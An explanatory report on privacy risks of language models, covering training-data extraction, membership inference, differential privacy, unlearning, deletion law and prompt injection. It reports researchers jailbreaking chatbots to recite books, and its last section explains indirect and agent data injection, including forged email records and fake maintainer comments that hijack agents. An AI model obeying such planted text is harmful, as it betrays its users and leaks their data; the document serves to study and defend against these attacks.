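The same paper proposed a measure called *k*-eidetic memorisation. A string is *k*-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training documents. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) points out that a low *k* is more worrying. Storing a common phrase does little harm, but storing a name and phone number that appeared on only one page could expose private information.

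In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that a simple, repetitive request could make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce passages of its training data. They couldn't see that data, so they counted only runs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection from the web. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages for about $200. OpenAI's training had made the model less likely to recite such text in ordinary use, but had not removed the text from the model.

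### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues also measured how much text a model can memorise. They trained small models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting it has to come from memorisation. The amount stored rose with the size of the training set until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

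If the same figure applies to larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits for each token. A chat of 500 tokens would get an average of about one bit, which isn't enough to store even a date of birth. (There are about 33,000 possible dates of birth for people under 90, so specifying one takes about 15 bits.)

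The exact figure depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites another estimate, about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 with a different set-up. All three figures lead to the same conclusion about the average chat. The larger uncertainty is how unevenly a model uses its capacity, since it may store some texts in full and almost nothing of others.

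### Strong membership tests on larger models

LiRA takes a lot of compute because it requires training many reference models, and for years researchers tried it only on small models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of web texts, so they knew which texts were in its training data. They used 128 reference models for each attack.

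The researchers reported the results mainly as AUC, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. With typical training, which uses each text once, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the largest model was only 0.553. For many texts, changing only the order of the training data could flip the test's prediction.

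For a model with 140 million parameters, the test was more accurate on its most confident predictions. Of the 1,000 texts it scored highest, 713 had been in the training data, compared with the 500 or so expected by chance. But Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of the 713. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, which corresponds to a *q* of about 0.00001. Detecting a record and extracting its contents are therefore separate risks, and being able to detect a record is weak evidence that it can be extracted.

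Morris and colleagues were more pessimistic about membership inference. They predicted that the plain loss test would do no better than guessing on an average record if a model had trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as they say all contemporary models do. The two results are compatible because Hayes and colleagues used a much stronger test and only about 20 tokens per parameter. Neither group tested a model as large as those behind commercial chatbots.

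### Books from commercial chatbots

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. For each book, they supplied a short opening passage and, if the model continued it well enough, repeatedly asked for more. They measured how much of the book the model reproduced in order, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

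The best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. GPT-4.1 produced only 4.0% before it refused to continue. The researchers had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1 first, but not the other two. The Claude run cost about $120. These figures don't rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each and reported their best results.

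The control was a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting the training data. None of the four models could continue it, which supports the view that they reproduced text in the other books from memory.

Most attempts to extract the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that an open-weight model was already known to have memorised. Famous novels are also copied and quoted widely online, unlike private chats. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that safeguards don't reliably stop a chatbot from reciting what it has memorised, but it provides little evidence of how often a model memorises a chat.

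### Fine-tuning on an organisation's own records

The insurer might fine-tune a model on its old claims to make the assistant's letters sound right. This is riskier than pre-training because the dataset is small and training usually repeats it several times. Many companies fine-tune only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found in one test that an adapter could store at least 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 20 million bits. If the insurer trained it on 2,000 letters of 500 tokens each, it would have 20 bits per token, enough in principle to store every letter word for word.

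Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested how much personal information can be recovered from a fine-tuned model. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and extended them into conversations with invented names, email addresses and other details. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on these conversations, then tried to recover particular people's details. The table shows how often the right answer was among the top 50 guesses for the medical data, before and after fine-tuning.

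| Detail | What the attacker knows | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | The person's name | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Email address | The record with personal details removed | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| City | The person's name | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| City | The record with personal details removed | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Date of birth | The person's name | 0% | 0.2% |
| Date of birth | The record with personal details removed | 0% | 2.6% |

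The people were invented, so the model could only guess their details before fine-tuning, and only the increase afterwards is evidence of memorisation. Many email addresses can be guessed from a person's name, and the researchers had to exclude New York and Los Angeles because the original model suggested them for nearly everyone. The set-up also helped the attacker, who could see the probabilities of individual tokens. The chatbot's answers contained the personal details, so training directly taught the model to produce them. Still, fifty guesses at an email address are few enough for a fraudster to try them all.

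In many real datasets, personal details appear only in the text a model reads, not in the answers it learns to write. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether models memorise such details, using 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans, a task that didn't require the patients' names, then gave them the text just before a name and the name's first letter. A model with 1 billion parameters completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards. Both totals covered only 15 different names, so fine-tuning made the model repeat names more often but did not expose more of them.

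Later training can also make memorized data easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports an experiment on three models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The researchers trained them further by rewarding correct answers to factual questions that contained no personal data. Afterwards the models produced more email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the failed energy company's emails. They produced none of the decoy addresses, which were absent from their training data, so the increase did not come simply from more guessing. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and the usual pre-release tests would have missed the change. The experiment covered only one type of data from one company, but it suggests that developers should repeat privacy tests after each stage of training.

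### What raises the risk

Repetition usually makes memorisation more likely. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of a dataset instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. But Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only at a much higher learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more.

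**Larger models** memorise more if the training data stays the same. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiment, fine-tuning lowered the share of email addresses found within five guesses by 0.6 percentage points for a model with 3 billion parameters, but raised it by 4.8 points for one with 7 billion and 13.8 points for one with 14 billion. In practice, developers usually give larger models more data. When Hayes and colleagues did this, memorisation did not increase steadily with model size. Szep and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did not consistently increase leaks from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

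**Small fine-tuning sets** leave the model more capacity for each record, and developers often train on them several times. Fine-tuning also comes late in training, and Hayes and colleagues found that texts seen near the end tend to be easier to detect as training data.

### The risk to one person's chat

Many researchers think that memorisation of a single chat poses little risk to an ordinary user. Mireshghallah and Li argue that text appearing fewer than four times in pre-training poses no significant privacy risk. The capacity estimates support their argument, since they allow about one bit of storage for an average chat. Hayes and colleagues' results also support it, because they could not extract even the texts they could detect.

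The main reply is that averages are a poor guide to unusual strings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet evidently stored nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, and a password takes far less space. A string can also recur across chats even if each chat is unique. A programmer may paste the same access key into a hundred coding sessions, or a woman going through a divorce may mention her husband's name and address in every conversation for months. Mireshghallah and Li themselves cite a count of about 12,000 working keys and passwords in a web archive from December 2024, and 63% of them appeared on more than one page.

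A provider has to consider the total risk across its users, even if the risk to each user is small enough to reasonably ignore. If it trains a model on a billion chats and an attacker can extract something sensitive from one in a million, 1,000 chats are exposed.

The reassuring evidence also comes mostly from pre-training, not fine-tuning. A user told only that her chats may "train" or "improve" a model can't tell which stage will use them. The risk of extraction looks small for an unremarkable chat that a developer uses once in pre-training, but that conclusion doesn't extend to a key pasted into a hundred sessions or to patient records that a hospital uses for fine-tuning.

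### What outsiders cannot test

The strongest tests require a list of the training texts, or at least a similar dataset for training reference models. Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so an outsider can't measure a test's false-positive rate on their models. Some researchers have therefore used documents published after a model was trained as examples of text it had not seen. They reported AUCs of around 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues explain that newer documents differ in subject and wording, so the tests may have detected when a document was written instead of whether it was in the training data.

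It can also be unclear whether a text counts as a member of the training set. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the set may overlap heavily with one inside it, and that a paraphrased training text may keep the sensitive details but no longer match the original. If a provider trained on a summary of Marsh's medical report, a test for the report's exact wording could miss it.

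Memorisation of private chats is harder for outside researchers to confirm. Nasr and colleagues could recognise training text because they had copies of much of the web, and Ahmed and colleagues had copies of the books, but nobody outside the provider has a copy of everyone's chats. If a chatbot produced a convincing account of a stranger's illness, a researcher usually couldn't tell whether it came from a real person's chat or was invented. A failed extraction isn't conclusive either, because a filter on the chatbot's output may block text that the model has memorised.

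A user could test whether her chats are used for training by leaving training switched on, typing the same random 20-digit number into many chats, and later giving the first ten digits to a newer model. A correct completion would be very strong evidence that the provider had trained the model on her chats, because the chance of guessing the other ten digits is one in 10 billion. A wrong answer would be much less informative, since the provider might have filtered out the number, skipped those chats, or trained on them without the model memorising it.

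## Limiting and removing personal data in trained models

Developers can control personal data best before training starts, when they can decline to collect a text, filter it or remove duplicate copies. During training, they can limit how much any single text changes the model. After training, they can only try to remove what the model has learned, and the available methods are either expensive or unreliable.

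### Collecting less, filtering and deduplicating

A model can't memorise a medical report that the provider never used for training. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests that developers who gather text from the web can leave out sites on sensitive subjects, respect a site's request not to be copied, and keep a list of people who object. A provider that trains on chats could also leave out every uploaded file, or every conversation that mentions a diagnosis.

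Filtering software searches the collected text for personal details and deletes either those details or the whole document. It can miss a diagnosis described in ordinary words. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model whose training data went through the same filters as the data for Google's earlier Gemma 2. Those filters removed certain personal information, but a test found that Gemma 2 had still memorised a detectable amount of its training text. The test didn't show how much of the memorised text was personal.

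Deduplication removes repeated copies, which should help because repetition usually makes memorisation more likely. Software can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near-copies by looking for long runs of shared words. But if a programmer has pasted the same access key into a hundred different coding sessions, all hundred copies of the key stay in because the sessions themselves differ. To find them, the model's developer would have to search for short recurring strings. Developers also repeat good documents on purpose, and Google's team sampled some up to seven times.

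### A record without a name

Suppose a filter removes Helen Marsh's name and address from her medical report but leaves her sex, her date of birth (14 March 1961) and the name of her village, which has 1,200 people. With about 33,000 possible dates of birth, the expected number of other villagers who share hers is 1,200 / 33,000, or about 0.04, so she is almost certainly the only villager born on that date. A neighbour who knows her date of birth could recognise the report as hers and read the rest of it.

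A stricter filter might replace the date with her age, 65. If ages were spread evenly, about 13 villagers would be 65, and six or seven of them would be women. But the report also says that she slipped on a kitchen floor flooded by a burst pipe, and the whole village knows whose kitchen flooded.

Removing names therefore doesn't make a record anonymous. The EDPB refers to an older European test of whether someone could single out a person in the data, link records about her, or infer something about her. A filter could also remove the age, the village and the accident, but that would leave little of the report to train on.

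### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, leaves the report in the training data and limits how much it can change the result. Let *D* be the provider's data and *D*′ the same data without Marsh's report. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every two data sets that differ in one record and every set *S* of possible finished models,

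Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Differential privacy requires training to involve chance, so that the same model could result with or without any one record. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely one record can make any result, and a smaller ε means more privacy. If δ (delta) is zero, including a record can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely when ε is 0.1, or 7.4 times as likely when ε is 2.

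The δ allows for rare exceptions, and it needs to be very small. A procedure that picked one of *n* people's records at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*, even though it would completely violate that person's privacy.

The bound also limits what an observer can learn about whether the provider used Marsh's report. Suppose the observer knows every other record, thinks there is an even chance that hers was included, and then examines the model. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

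Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] / (Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] + Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*])

With δ = 0, this can't exceed *e*^ε / (1 + *e*^ε), which is about 52% for ε = 0.1 and 88% for ε = 2. An ε of 2 therefore allows a fairly confident guess in the worst case. If the observer's initial belief were only 1%, it could rise to about 7% with the same ε.

This limits only what the model reveals because of her record. The model could still learn where she works from the hospital's website.

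### A person with ten records

The definition compares data sets that differ in one record, but Marsh may have written ten letters to the insurer. Removing one letter can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to *e*^ε, so removing all ten can change it by a factor of up to *e*^(10ε). An ε of 0.1 per letter becomes 1 for Marsh, and the observer's belief can rise to 73% instead of 52%. An ε of 2 per letter becomes 20, which allows odds of about 485 million to one.

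These are upper limits, and the actual leak may be far smaller, particularly if her letters have little in common. But a developer can't promise her more protection than the bound guarantees. The developer would do better to make the person the protected unit, by treating all ten letters as one record and limiting their combined effect. This requires knowing which records belong to whom. An account identifies who wrote a chat but not who it is about, so the man who asked a chatbot about his sister's schizophrenia would be protected, but his sister might not be.

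### Private gradient descent

In ordinary training, the developer repeatedly takes a batch of examples, calculates a small change to the parameters that would improve the model's predictions on those examples, and makes that change. The change comes from the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter. The private version, usually called DP-SGD, is the standard algorithm for differentially private training, according to *LLM-CEG* (2026), a paper on privacy auditing. Each step of DP-SGD works as follows.

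1. **Sampling.** The software picks a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. **Per-example gradients.** It computes a separate gradient for each example. Ordinary training needs only the average, which is cheaper.
3. **Clipping.** It measures the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and shrinks any that exceed a limit *C* until they have length *C*. If *C* is 1 and Marsh's unusual letter produces a gradient of length 8, the software divides every entry by 8.
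4. **Noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds a random number to each entry of the total. These numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ*C*, where σ is the "noise multiplier". It then divides by the batch size and updates the parameters.
5. **Accounting.** Every step reveals a little more about the data. A program called a privacy accountant tracks the total over the whole run and gives the final ε for a chosen δ.

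Clipping caps the influence of Marsh's letter, and the noise hides the influence that remains. The model still learns patterns that many examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. Private training therefore needs very large batches. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of text per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61.

Although that noise is smaller than the largest contribution one sequence could make, the random selection of sequences for each batch adds protection. The 13 trillion tokens of training data make about 13 billion sequences, so each had only about one chance in 25,000 of entering a particular batch. The accountant includes this uncertainty in its calculation.

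### What privacy cost VaultGemma

Google used differential privacy throughout the pre-training of VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model. At its release in 2025, it was the largest open-weight model trained this way. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. This δ is slightly more than one divided by the number of training sequences, so the guarantee alone would not rule out a procedure that publishes one sequence at random, though the training algorithm, DP-SGD, doesn't work that way.

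The guarantee applies to single sequences, so it is weaker for a long document, which may fill several sequences, and for text that is repeated in the data. If a one-page letter entered the data seven times, the bound for that letter would be an ε of 14.

Sinha and colleagues ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some text.

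The loss of quality was large. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) later asked VaultGemma and other models to write encyclopaedia articles from their titles. Software split each article into claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. The table combines these results with Google's tests.

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
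|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims, articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims, articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google's team compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The most discouraging result is that VaultGemma and GPT-2 scored about the same on science articles. The articles all dated from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them, while GPT-2, released in 2019, could not have.

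Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 is a newer design with different training data. Gemma 2 used the same data as VaultGemma and scored 50.3% on the science articles, but the version tested had twice as many parameters. Nobody has published a comparison of VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.

### Private fine-tuning

A company can limit DP-SGD to fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than also using it in pre-training. This protects the insurer's old claims but not the data the model memorised in pre-training.

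Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. On AI topics, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With differentially private fine-tuning, the figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, where a lower ε means stronger privacy. The difference between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 could have been due to chance. Student raters found a wider gap between these two models on a small sample of the better articles, where the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

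A private model is meant to have trouble learning facts that appear only once, such as Marsh's phone number. But it tends to produce false text instead of leaving the fact out, because noise spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, many of them wrong. The same paper shows this with a toy model that built sentences by counting which word followed which. Of 25,000 possible sentences, 2,000 were true, and the more noise the researchers added to the counts, the more false sentences the model produced.

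They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13, it failed to learn even those that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. The data set was tiny, with five facts at each frequency, so these thresholds don't apply to a model trained on trillions of tokens, but they are more relevant to an insurer with 2,000 letters.

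Such an insurer could use private fine-tuning to teach its assistant the style of a letter, and have the assistant retrieve the facts from a document store. It could then remove a customer's details by deleting her file from the store, without changing the model.

### Retraining, separable parts and approximate unlearning

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the aim of unlearning as removing the influence of chosen "forget data" from a trained model while preserving its performance on the remaining "retain data". The only simple way to do this completely is to retrain the model from scratch without the forget data. Google used 2,048 specialised chips to train even VaultGemma, a small model, so no provider could retrain a model every time a customer withdraws permission to use their data.

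Providers regularly replace their models, however, and can leave out of each new training run everything people have deleted since the last one. This amounts to complete unlearning with a delay if the provider retires the old model. If it has published the old model's parameters, it can't recall the copies.

Training in separable parts reduces the computation needed for retraining. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a version called SISA, in which the developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete Marsh's letter, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of retraining all 20. If her ten letters were assigned to parts at random, the developer would have to retrain about eight models, so it should keep each person's records together. Each model also trains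 on only a twentieth of the data, which makes it worse, and every question has to go through all 20 models. The idea suits fine-tuning better. The insurer could train a separate adapter on each year's claims and retrain just one when a customer asks for deletion.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget data, changing the parameters so that the model predicts it less well. If the developer continues for too long, the model gets worse at everything, so many methods minimise a combined quantity such as

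*L*(retain data) − λ · *L*(forget data)

where *L* is the loss and λ sets how strongly to forget. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the unwanted answers less likely, but pushes less hard as the model moves away from them. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know". All of these take much less computing than retraining, but they leave open whether the information has gone or the model has merely stopped producing it.

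### Whether removed knowledge returns

Researchers often test this by training the supposedly cleaned model a little more, which they call relearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports such a test of several methods for removing hazardous knowledge of biology from a model with 7 billion parameters. Nearly all of the model's performance on the biology questions returned after 200 training steps of eight examples each. None of the methods, including the paper's own, withstood the retraining.

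A high score for forgetting gives little assurance that the forgetting will survive further training on the same material. *BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method and tests it on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. On one version of the test, a language model judge gave the method 0.970 out of 1 for forgetting the right things and keeping the rest. One pass of further training on the forgotten material weakened both BLADE and a rival method.

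Training a model on the forgotten facts teaches it those facts again, so this test needs a comparison with a model retrained without the data, which has to learn them from scratch. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the retrained model learned the facts most slowly, while models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers recovered them rapidly. This is good evidence that those models had retained traces of the facts. Models treated with the paper's own method recovered them at a speed in between.

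A model can also recover forgotten material without being trained on it again. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes models that did so after a small amount of training on related but harmless data. It also cites an attack that recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge by adding specially chosen strings to the prompt, without access to the model's parameters. The survey concludes that methods based on gradient ascent often suppress knowledge instead of erasing it.

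*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that removed information can return because most unlearning methods mainly change the dominant components of the model's internal representations (the directions in which its internal numbers vary most), and further training easily reverses those changes. The paper proposes changing the minor components instead, and reports much less recovery. No independent group appears to have confirmed this result yet.

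How much this matters for a deletion request depends on who can train the model. Outsiders can't retrain a model that the provider keeps on its own servers unless the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. If it does, the provider can reapply the removal after each customer's fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* found that this takes little compute and is at least partly effective. Once the parameters are public, the provider can't do this to other people's copies. Several of these tests concern biology or computer security, subjects that appear in thousands of documents. A phone number from a single chat may be easier to remove, but the results don't establish that.

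### Blocking an answer

A provider can also filter the model's output to block any answer containing Marsh's phone number. The filter takes effect at once and costs little, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Someone who steals the model gets it without the filter, and a user might get around it by asking for the number in words or backwards. The provider also has to keep the number on a list to recognise it, which is awkward if Marsh has asked the company to delete it. Blocking her name instead would also block answers about every other Helen Marsh.

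Training a model to refuse changes its parameters, but it may only teach the model not to answer, without removing the personal data. A tester should switch off the filters and examine the model directly to tell whether the data has been removed or only blocked. The EDPB accepts output filters as a safeguard, but says that regulators judging whether a model is anonymous should also consider direct access to it.

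### What a deletion right requires of a model

The GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, such as when a company has used it unlawfully. If Marsh has that right, the provider has to delete her stored chat. Whether it also has to do something about the model depends partly on whether the model contains personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about that.

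The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Discussion Paper* (2024) argues that language models contain no personal data. It points out that a model splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is information about her. The parameters record how such fragments tend to combine across all the training text. The EU's highest court has treated codes such as vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but those codes are meant to identify a particular person or thing, and parameters are not. Extracting training data also takes expertise, money and usually the original data for comparison, and the law counts only means of identification that are legal and reasonably practical. The Commissioner concludes that a person's right to erasure covers what goes into and comes out of the system, but not the model itself.

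The argument about fragments is weak because it would apply equally to a text file, in which no single letter is information about Mia Müller. The test should be whether someone can extract the information. Ahmed and colleagues later extracted nearly a whole Harry Potter novel for about $120, which shows that a model can hold a particular text and that recovering it can be cheap. The Commissioner's point about comparison is stronger, because a stranger who gets a plausible account of Marsh's illness usually can't tell whether it is made up.

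The EDPB took a different position in December 2024, five months after the Hamburg paper. It wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting anyone's personal data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant, taking into account all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. This approach fits the evidence on memorisation better than a rule that covers every model. The test is hard for a developer to satisfy, because the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, and a failed attack is weak evidence of that. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, was still asking for views in the summer of 2025. Its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal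 data in AI models* (2025) cites the EDPB on memorisation.

Under the EDPB's view, a request need not lead to retraining. Regulators can fine a developer or order it to erase part of a data set or, in serious cases, the whole data set or the model. They may consider factors such as the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and technical and financial feasibility. For one person's chat, a regulator might well require only that the developer delete the stored copy, filter the model's answers and leave the chat out of the next model's training data.

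The disagreement also affects the insurer. On the Hamburg view, the insurer's use of a model isn't unlawful just because the provider trained it unlawfully. The EDPB expects the insurer to make appropriate checks before using the model, for example on where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has already found a violation.

### Orders to delete models in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models without deciding whether the models contain personal data. Mintz (2024), a law firm, traces the practice to a settlement over data collected illegally from Facebook users. The settlement required the deletion of any algorithms derived from that data.

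The best-known case concerns Everalbum, whose photo app switched on face recognition automatically for most users. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photos and, within 90 days, the models and algorithms it had built from its users' pictures. A year later, under the new name Paravision, the company confirmed that it had deleted the models and algorithms.

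An order to delete a model trained on unlawfully used data takes away what the company gained by breaking the rules. Nobody has to prove that a photo can be extracted from the model. Approximate unlearning wouldn't satisfy the order, because the adjusted model would still derive from the photos. The remedy is also blunt, especially for models with many uses. Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models, but deleting a general chatbot because a small share of its training data was unlawful would affect everyone who relied on it.

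The FTC now seems less willing to use this remedy. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the agency set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing company, partly because the order "unduly burdens" innovation. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March that people view the deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures".

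That same month, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly 3 million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The order mainly requires OkCupid not to misrepresent its privacy practices, according to Mondaq's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return To Section 5 Deception Complaints*. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, told a member of Congress in April that it had deleted the models trained on the photos. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long they had been in use.

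## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what a model reads

If the claims assistant can open Helen Marsh's medical report and send email, an attacker may be able to steal the report by putting instructions in text the assistant will read. The attacker then doesn't have to extract it from a trained model.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. A customer might tell the insurer's assistant to disregard its payment limit and approve her claim. In an indirect injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, the attacker leaves text in something the assistant will read later, such as the white type on the plumber's invoice, and the user is a victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates direct injection to September 2022 and indirect injection to 2023, and notes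 that a single poisoned document can compromise everyone whose assistant retrieves it.

One way to tell an injection from a jailbreak is to ask whether anyone could legitimately make the same request. A claims manager could properly ask the assistant to email a claim file to the insurer's solicitor, so the same instruction in an invoice is wrong only because of who wrote it. A jailbreak asks for something nobody is supposed to get from the model, such as malware.

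Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop an injection that asks for something ordinary. Brodt and colleagues explain that an attacker needs to add a jailbreak only if the model would otherwise refuse the injected request.

### False data that gives no order

If the plumber worked for four hours but charges for six, that is ordinary fraud. The assistant reads the invoice correctly and pays too much, but a human clerk would probably have done the same.

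*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits how a model reads its input, again without giving it an instruction. An email tool passes each message to the model as a record with labelled fields. The mail system fills in the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. An attacker can write a body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another. The fake second record has the claims manager's address in the sender field and a note that she has approved the claim. The mail software treats this as one email, but the model may read it as two and pay the claim.

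The difference can be written down. Let *M* be the model's output, *I* its instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *a* the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. An instruction injection succeeds if

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *a*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *a*, *T*, *U*)

which means that the model behaves as if the text had been among its instructions. An agent data injection succeeds if

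*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *a*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *a*, *U*)

In that case the assistant continues its user's task but relies on facts the attacker supplied. Defences that look for misplaced instructions tend to miss this. When Choi and colleagues tested advanced agent defences, instruction injection succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and agent data injection up to 50%. They also got coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to run an attacker's commands by posting a comment that seemed to come from a project's maintainer. They class agent data injection as a kind of indirect prompt injection, which seems right because the agent still does what the attacker wants.

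### One sequence of tokens

The insurer's standing instructions, the handler's question, the customer's email and the invoice all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but those markers are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to treat the text after them differently. The model has only learned from examples to usually obey some parts and merely read others.

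The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website may build a database command by joining its own code to whatever a visitor types in the "name" box. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the database may run that command. Prompt injection has much the same cause, since a language model also receives its owner's instructions mixed with outsiders' text.

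Databases have a remedy for injection that language models lack. A programmer can send the database the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database will then never run the text, whatever it contains. An equivalent would be hard to design for a claims assistant, which is supposed to act on some of what customers write. For example, "Please send me a copy of my policy" is an outsider's request in an untrusted email, but the assistant should usually grant it.

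A database also follows exact rules, so a single wrong character can make an attack fail. Choi and colleagues found that models, by contrast, can treat even poor imitations of a record's punctuation as real, including quotation marks that the software had labelled as plain text. Across six models, such imitations worked in 31% to 43% of tests on JSON, a common data format, and in 33% to 100% of tests on web pages. SQL injection mostly affects a database, whereas a hijacked agent can misuse everything connected to it.

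### Routes into the context window

| Route | How the attacker's text gets there |
|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address can send one |
| Web pages | The attacker owns the page, or posts a review or comment on someone else's |
| Shared files | A supplier sends an invoice, or many people can edit the document |
| Code repositories | The attacker writes a comment or proposes a change to the code |
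| Stored memory | An earlier injection makes the assistant save a note, which returns in later conversations |
| Tool descriptions | The text that explains a tool to the model contains extra orders |
| Malicious add-ons | The attacker publishes a connector or a "skill" (packaged instructions for agents) and waits for people to install it |

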